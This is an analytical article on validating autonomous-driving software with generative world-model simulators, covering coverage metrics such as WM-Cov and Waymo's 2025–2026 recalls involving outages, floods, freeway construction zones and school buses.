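A text prompt for snow changes what OmniDreams draws, but a separate program in AlpaSim calculates how the car moves. Unless the tester also changes the physics settings, the car has the same grip in snow as on a dry road, and it could drive through a metre of generated floodwater without slowing down. A network could drive through a convincing snowstorm at its usual speed and pass. The test would give some evidence about whether the network can find the lane in snow, but none about whether the car could stop.

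Unusual objects cause a different problem. When NVIDIA edited an animal or other uncommon object into the first image, the object often became distorted or moved inconsistently, because AlpaSim's drawing had no box for it. The researchers trained another version of the model with some boxes randomly removed, so that it learned to move objects without them. They show example images but give no measurements. Scoring may also be hard, because a simulator that has no position for an elephant needs another way to detect that the car has hit it.

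The physics in generated video can also be wrong. NVIDIA tested Cosmos 3 on Physics-IQ, a benchmark of 396 real scenes that involve effects such as collisions and flowing liquids. The model receives the start of a recording, generates what happens next, and is scored on how closely the result matches the real recording. A score of 100 means it matches as closely as real recordings of the same kind of event match each other. The largest Cosmos 3 model scored 43.8 given a single image and 59.7 given three seconds of video. Both were the highest scores in NVIDIA's comparison among models that made one attempt at each scene. When the model made several attempts and a scoring program chose among them, its scores rose to 48.9 and 63.4.

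People who judged the same model's videos found much less wrong with them. They answered yes-or-no questions about whether each video showed what it should, including whether it obeyed physical laws. On videos generated from a single image, the model scored 89.6, compared with 94.4 for real videos. The two tests use different scenes and scales, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But a video can satisfy viewers even when things don't move as they would have in reality, and whether a car stops in time depends on that movement.

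NVIDIA's driving tests show a similar difference. Annotators rated 486 generated clips from 1 to 3, once for overall realism and once for whether lanes, crossings and road users were in the right places:

| Model | Realism | Correct placement |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier driving model (Cosmos-Transfer2.5) | 2.59 | 2.47 |
| Cosmos 3, smaller version | 2.82 | 2.50 |
| Cosmos 3, larger version | 2.86 | 2.45 |

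The newer models look considerably more realistic, but they don't place things any more accurately. For a lane-keeping network, a misplaced lane line matters more than an unrealistic-looking tree.

Lidar is even harder to simulate, because ordinary video contains no laser measurements. The model presumably has to learn how scenes appear to Waymo's sensors from vehicles that carry them. Those vehicles have rarely if ever encountered a tornado or a lion, so the model has to extrapolate from what they have scanned. This may work well for an elephant, whose scan depends mainly on its size and shape. Floodwater is more difficult, because a smooth surface can reflect laser pulses away from the car, and the water may appear as a hole or not at all. Dense snow and flying debris can scatter the pulses in ways that depend on details no camera recorded.

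Waymo's cars also use radar. The company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) explains that radar works through heavy rain, fog and dust that obscure the cameras. Waymo's February announcement mentions generated camera and lidar data but not radar. A test in generated fog without realistic radar would leave out the sensor that should help most.

### How the developers support their models

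Waymo's main answer to doubts about realism is that its model can convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's own sensors would have recorded. The company shows examples from Norway, Death Valley and Arches National Park, and says this method gives "the highest degree of realism and factuality". Dashcam video is better evidence than a text prompt because the road and weather in it were real. But a dashcam does not record lidar or the views from Waymo's other cameras, so the model has to generate those, and there are no measurements to check them against.

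A company could measure this part of the gap by taking a drive recorded by one of its own cars, giving the model only the front camera's video, and comparing the generated lidar scans with the real ones. Doing this in light snow and then in heavier snow would show whether the errors grow as conditions become less familiar. Waymo's announcement contains example clips but no such comparison.

Waymo also uses an AI system called the Critic to find undesirable driving on the road and in simulation. The company says that without a good critic, its driving system would risk "grading its own homework". The Critic can find a car that brakes too late among billions of simulated miles. But because it evaluates the driving, it might not detect errors in the simulated conditions, such as ice with too much grip.

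NVIDIA researchers ran four driving systems through 501 recorded scenes twice, changing only the source of the images, which was OmniDreams in one run and NuRec, the reconstruction system described earlier, in the other. The four systems ranked in the same order in both simulators by their total rate of collisions and departures from the road. NVIDIA considers this direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful substitute for the real world when comparing driving systems.

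The experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. Three of the four systems were the same model with four, two and one cameras, so almost any reasonable simulator should have ranked them in that order. NVIDIA had built the fourth from OmniDreams itself. Matching ranks also don't show that the failure rates are right, because a simulator that doubled every system's rate would produce the same order.

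The reference was also a reconstruction, not a real drive. To keep it reliable, the researchers counted an incident only if the car was within 4 metres of the recorded path. All the scenes came from recordings by a real car. The comparison therefore supports using OmniDreams where reconstruction already works, but it does not cover the larger swerves and unrecorded conditions for which a tester would most want a world model.

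A second experiment tested views further from the recorded path. The researchers replayed the same drives through both simulators and measured FVD. The two were about equally good near the path, but further away NuRec's images quickly became worse, while those from OmniDreams changed much less. This is an advantage because a smeared image of the next lane can cause a driving system to make errors. But FVD, like FID, is a poor check on whether things are in the right place. If OmniDreams generates a plausible parked van where there was a side street, the score may hardly change.

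NVIDIA's developers also acknowledge that generating video takes much more computing than rendering a reconstruction. On one graphics processor, the four-camera version produces 12 images a second for each camera, compared with 30 in the recordings.

### Requested, realized and valid coverage

A tester who asks a world model for fog may get a clear morning, or fog in which the car ahead merges into the road. Neither result should count as a test of fog. Cui and colleagues designed WM-Cov, published in August 2026, to distinguish such cases. It analyzes the records of finished runs, so it works with any simulator that provides enough information.

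WM-Cov starts with a list of requested conditions. After the runs, it identifies the conditions that actually appeared, which it calls realized, and those supported by at least one valid run. A run isn't valid if an artifact caused its outcome or if it merely repeats an earlier failure. The method then calculates three kinds of coverage:

- requested-to-realized coverage = number of requested conditions that appeared / number requested
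- realized-to-valid coverage = number of conditions with valid evidence / number that appeared
- valid coverage = number of requested conditions with valid evidence / number requested

Suppose a tester requests ten conditions, and the simulator produces eight of them plus two others. Six of the ten conditions produced have valid evidence, including five that the tester requested. Requested-to-realized coverage is 80%, realized-to-valid coverage is 60%, and valid coverage is 50%. Multiplying the first two gives 48% instead of 50% because realized-to-valid coverage also counts the unrequested conditions. A report that gave only the number of conditions requested would imply twice as much coverage as the evidence supports.

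### Requests that a simulator did not complete

Cui and colleagues tried the first step on DriveArena, a closed-loop platform in which the generative model WorldDreamer produces the camera images. They made 360 requests, using two driving systems, two durations and six descriptions: cloudy weather, rain at dusk, night rain with blocked views, fog at dawn with cyclists, a closed lane at roadworks, and an aggressive cut-in near a crosswalk.

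| Driving system | 5-second runs completed | 7.5-second runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 84 of 90 | 58 of 90 |
| VAD | 90 of 90 | 72 of 90 |

In total, 304 requests (84%) were fully realized and the other 56 produced only partial records. Of the longer runs, 28% were incomplete, compared with 3% of the shorter ones. This could bias a test campaign if the dangerous part of a scenario comes near the end. The largest single failure occurred under the easiest description, cloudy weather, where UniAD did not respond in any of its 15 longer runs. This points to a software problem rather than difficult conditions.

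In a second set of 80 requests on other routes, with only the cloudy and rainy descriptions, 74 were fully realized.

In this experiment, "fully realized" means that the whole chain of programs ran and left a complete record. The researchers did not test whether the images showed the requested weather. A request for fog that produced a complete drive on a clear morning could therefore be among the 304, although under WM-Cov's own definition the condition would not have been realized. The 84% measures how reliably the software ran, and the share of requests that produced the right weather could be much lower.

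As a partial remedy, NVIDIA's evaluation of Cosmos 3 used a vision-language model to judge whether generated clips had the requested weather, time of day, region and road surface. All three models in the comparison scored 0.90. This kind of check could identify clips that wrongly show a clear morning, but not fog that looks right and hides too little of the road.

### Artifacts among dangerous events

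The researchers extracted 1,219 apparently dangerous events from the logs of TeraSim, an open-source traffic simulator. They labelled 230 as valid failures of the driving system, 299 as valid safety-critical events and 690 as artifacts, such as an emergency stop caused by a gap in the simulator's map. More than half of the events were therefore not evidence about the driving system.

The pool contains 140 collisions with pedestrians, 90 with vehicles and 989 cases of hard braking. The 230 collisions match the number of valid failures, and the hard-braking cases match the total number of safety-critical events and artifacts. The researchers therefore appear to have accepted every collision as valid and classed only hard-braking cases as artifacts. If so, the 57% artifact rate is a reason not to treat sudden stops as failures, but it doesn't suggest that most of TeraSim's crashes are unrealistic.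 The rate also can't be used to estimate how often OmniDreams or Waymo's model produces artifacts, because TeraSim simulates traffic without generating video.

Suppose engineers have time to examine only 100 of these events. Cui and colleagues compared several ways of choosing them. Their combined rule repeatedly picks the event with the highest score:

score = risk + realism + new valid coverage − similarity to events already chosen − artifact score

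Each term has a weight that the tester sets. The main results were as follows:

| How the 100 events were chosen | Coverage | Valid failures | Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.2364 | 15 | 55 |
| Coverage only | 0.2426 | 17 | 58 |
| Risk only | 0.0924 | 100 | 0 |
| Realism only | 0.1499 | 100 | 0 |
| Combined rule | 0.2289 | 99 | 0 |

Engineers spend more than half of their time on artifacts when the choice is based on coverage alone. Choosing for risk alone finds only valid failures, but they are very similar to each other. The combined rule keeps nearly all the valid failures and about 94% of the highest coverage.

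Random choice gets slightly more coverage than the combined rule, so the combined rule's only advantage is the quality of its events. Cui and colleagues also include the validity label among the attributes they use to describe events, so choosing an artifact increases coverage if "artifact" counts as one of the values to cover.

### A selector that knows the answers

The combined rule selected no artifacts, but the researchers judged it on something already built into its formula. Events they consider artifacts or invalid receive a high artifact score, which the rule subtracts when selecting events. With 529 other events available, it could fill all 100 places without them. The result shows that the formula works as intended, but not that it could detect an artifact no one had identified beforehand.

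The same applies to a harder test, which used a pool of events the researchers built to resemble a world model's output. As the share of artifact-like events in the pool rose from 10% to 55%, the number selected by risk alone rose from about 26 to 67 out of 100. The combined rule selected none at any level. Choosing by risk alone therefore works poorly when artifacts look dangerous. But in real use, the artifact score would have to come from software or people that sometimes make mistakes, and the experiment doesn't show how quickly the combined rule's advantage would shrink as mistakes increased.

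Everything therefore depends on the labels. The researchers checked them on a sample of 141 events, and exact agreement was only 0.411, or 58 events. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.281:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reported figures imply that chance alone would produce agreement on about 18% of the events.

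Most disagreements were about whether a failure was a duplicate. There was perfect agreement on which events were artifacts, so the low kappa does not undermine the count of 690. However, the authors reviewed the disagreements themselves, and people outside the project might judge them differently.

Disagreement about duplicates matters for the other main result. The three labels in the TeraSim pool account for all 1,219 events, so none is labelled a duplicate. The 99 valid failures that the combined rule selected could therefore include many versions of the same crash, and an engineer who examined them might find five or fifty faults to fix.

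### When to stop testing

WM-Cov also includes a rule for deciding when more runs are no longer worthwhile. The tester looks at the most recent w runs and may stop when all of the following hold:

- Valid coverage has grown by less than a chosen amount.
- The number of new types of valid failure is below a chosen limit.
- The uncertainty interval around the estimated failure rate is narrow enough.
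- Artifacts are below a chosen share of the runs.
- No required condition still lacks evidence.

This is more demanding than stopping after a fixed number of runs or at a coverage target. Cui and colleagues report that, on their constructed pool, the combined rule reached its stopping point after 66 runs, while choosing runs for coverage alone took 109. That demonstration used coverage, new failure types and artifacts, but not the width of the uncertainty interval. Even if the 66 runs had been a random sample, an estimated failure rate of 50% would have had a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

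A period without new failures is also weak evidence that none remain. If one type of failure occurs in 1% of runs, a tester who looks at the last 50 runs has about a 60% chance of seeing none of it. A larger window helps, but the rule still depends on what the simulator generates. A world model that keeps producing slight variations of the same few scenes will soon stop revealing new failures. Once the required conditions have some evidence, such a simulator can therefore satisfy the rule sooner than a more varied one.

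## Conditions that deployed robotaxis mishandled

A company that stops testing before it has found every serious fault may learn of the rest from incidents on public roads. The public record of Waymo's incidents is unusually detailed, partly because the company has to file recall reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo owns the cars, so a recall usually means updating their software or restricting where they drive.

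The recall reports describe what the cars did but contain little about how Waymo had tested them, so readers usually have to infer why the tests missed a fault.

### Five causes of a missed condition

The same failure on a flooded road could have any of five causes, and each needs a different correction:

| Cause | What went wrong in testing | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| The condition was absent | No test included a flooded road | Add flooded roads |
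| The simulation was wrong | The simulated water was easier to detect or drive through than real water | Compare it with real floods |
| A combination was missing | Tests included floods on slow streets and dry fast roads, but no floods on fast roads | Test them together |
| A wrong response passed | The car slowed down and drove into the flood, and the test counted this as a success | Change the pass criterion |
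| Many cars were affected at once | One car stopped and got help, but no test had hundreds of cars asking for help together | Simulate the fleet and its support staff |

A coverage figure can show that flooding is missing from the tests if flooding is on the list of conditions to cover. It can also show that a combination of conditions is missing if the tester counts combinations. Any of the other three causes could be present even when coverage is 100%.

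A fault can also reach the road after the tests have found it, if the company decides the risk is acceptable. The recall report might look much the same as it would if the tests had missed the fault.

### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a power outage hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo said that its cars wait until a remote worker answers. Waymo had 829 vehicles in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

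GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports nearly 1,600 robotaxi stops of two minutes or more. People had to move about 60 cars by hand, and one car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), Waymo told the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". San Francisco reported three events to the regulator that directly affected the fire department's response, and warned that its records were incomplete.

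Waymo had already designed a response to dark traffic lights, and it says that its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages. In this larger outage, far more cars needed help at once.

If remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars send 25, the queue grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait seven and a half minutes. A simulation of one car at one dark traffic light would miss this delay, however realistic its images were, because the car would get a prompt answer and pass the test. To find the fault, a tester would have to simulate the fleet, the staff and the traffic that waiting cars block. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking each other, which is hard to resolve if remote staff deal with each car separately.

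The record therefore strongly supports the many-cars explanation. It also suggests that a wrong response may have passed testing, because stopping to ask is reasonable for one car but harmful when hundreds do it. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo changed both its operations and the cars' behaviour. It can now send instructions to the whole fleet in a regional outage so the cars don't need to ask, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

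It is less clear why the answers took so long. The 7,000 crossings would have averaged about 11 a minute over the 11 hours. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that about 70 remote staff were on duty for the whole fleet, which sounds like enough even if every crossing had led to a request. The requests may have been heavily bunched, as Waymo says. CBS News also reports that the mobile network failed and cars lost contact with the company, which would have caused delays regardless of staffing.

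The new instructions cover dark traffic lights, but many cars can get stuck together for other reasons. Waymo vehicles were involved in gridlock again during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies.

### The flooded road in San Antonio

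On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The water swept it into a creek, SFist reports. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because its software could also let them drive into floodwater on other fast roads.

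The car detected the water but responded wrongly. Tests could have missed this error if they counted slowing down as a success, which would be reasonable for a puddle. SFist suggests that Waymo may have overcorrected an earlier version of the software, which sometimes stopped in traffic for small puddles. That is a guess based on a video, but it shows why the pass criterion is hard to set, since penalising every unnecessary stop may encourage the car to drive into deep water.

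The recall applies only to higher-speed roads, so it is also plausible that Waymo's simulations didn't combine flooding with higher speeds. The Waymo World Model could depict flooding by February 2026, but the example Waymo showed was a cul-de-sac, where cars drive slowly. The public record doesn't show whether Waymo tested the recalled software on that scene or any other simulated flood. The recall also covers software dating back to March 2022, long before Waymo showed that example.

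Waymo may not have tested floods on fast roads, or it may have tested them with simulated water that was easier to cross than real water, whose depth and current are hard to judge from the surface. Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank on the recall form, so it is unclear which explanation is correct.

Waymo's first remedy was to narrow the cars' operational design domain, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads when flooding was likely. This can prevent accidents, but it depends on predicting where the water will be. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. In its response to the recall, NHTSA asked for an amended report describing the final remedy, which Waymo was still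 developing.

### Closed freeway lanes

When Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, its software engineering director, Pierre Kreitmann, said that construction and police activity can be different on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). The company had therefore probably considered freeway construction zones before the launch, but his remark doesn't show what its tests included.

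The following spring, 13 cars drove into closed sections of freeway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes one case in Phoenix on 11 April and five more on 19 April, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs they had failed to recognise. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles.

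The report says that in the Bay Area events the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. It doesn't say how many cars each reason applied to. A failure to recognise the zone could mean that the tests lacked such closures, or that simulated cones and signs were easier to recognise than real ones. Giving too much priority to other hazards suggests that the tests lacked closures combined with those hazards. A car might stay out of a closed lane on an empty freeway but cross the cones when something in its own lane looks dangerous.

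Seven cars made the mistake on the same day. In the power outage, each car's request made the others wait longer, but at a closed lane each car would probably have made the same mistake alone, because they all ran similar software. For the same reason, the seven events are not independent evidence of how often the software fails.

Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. In August, Waymo wrote that simulation lets it discover and test some of the rarest events before its cars meet them. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software again on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*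 (Wilkins, 2026) reports that three days later, three cars drove into lanes closed with cones.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo suspended freeway service in other states too, and on 19 November it filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. It had not yet finished a remedy.

The June update may still have helped. There were 13 events in the spring and 11 in the autumn, but the fleet had grown, and a fair comparison would need the number of closures the cars met in each period. The later failures show that the tests behind the update didn't represent every closure the cars would meet. By June, Waymo had 13 real failures to replay, but software that passed those replays could still fail at other arrangements of cones and signs.

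### A hidden police officer and a stopped school bus

Waymo's second recall, filed on 19 November, is the clearest example of conditions combining dangerously. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the crash that led to it. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car stopped when an officer directing traffic signalled it to. Cross traffic then hid the officer from view. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

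The car failed because it saw the signal and then lost sight of the officer. It might have passed separate tests of a visible officer and a blocked view. Even pairwise coverage could miss the fault, because a test in which the view was blocked first and the officer appeared afterwards would be enough to cover the pair. The recall documents don't establish whether, before the crash, Waymo had tested a signal followed by a blocked view. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

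School buses may be another case in which a wrong response passed testing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus, then set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. According to the report, Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles. A car could have scored well on a test of that feature by moving on, though this is only an inference. As with the closed lanes, the first remedy was not enough. The Straits Times reports that NHTSA is now investigating violations, most of which happened after Waymo said it had installed the new software.

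Other operators have had problems too. Amazon's Zoox recalled its driverless software after a crash (Daily Dot, *I would never get in a car with no driver*). NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). Neither article describes the conditions involved, so they don't help identify a cause.

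### Why the average record can still be good

These failures happened while Waymo was reporting 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* also cites Waymo's claim, based on its data from 170 million miles, that its cars were 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. The newspaper's separate analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although the number of crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew.

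The two records are compatible partly because most of the failures weren't crashes. None of the reported closed-lane events involved a collision, and blocking an ambulance doesn't count towards a crash rate. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found the same pattern of fewer serious crashes alongside disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

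The average would also have stayed good if some of the failures had been much worse, because closed lanes make up so little of the driving. If all 13 of the spring's construction-zone events had ended in a serious crash, Waymo would have had about 16 serious crashes up to the end of June 2026 instead of 3, still 72% below the 58 expected from human drivers.

Restrictions can also improve the average. When Waymo keeps its cars off freeways or flood-prone roads, the cars then encounter fewer of the conditions they handled badly, even if they handle those conditions no better than before.

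These cases are weaker evidence that real roads have a heavy tail of surprises, each too rare to prepare for. Floods, power cuts and roadworks are familiar to drivers, and Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again after a remedy meant to prevent it. But public records probably overrepresent repeated failures, because a single strange incident is less likely to lead to a recall.

California's regulator banned Waymo's cars from state freeways, calling their freeway driving an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering active construction zones where people were working, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The risk to those workers depends on what a car does when it reaches the cones, and millions of safe miles on other roads are very little evidence of that.
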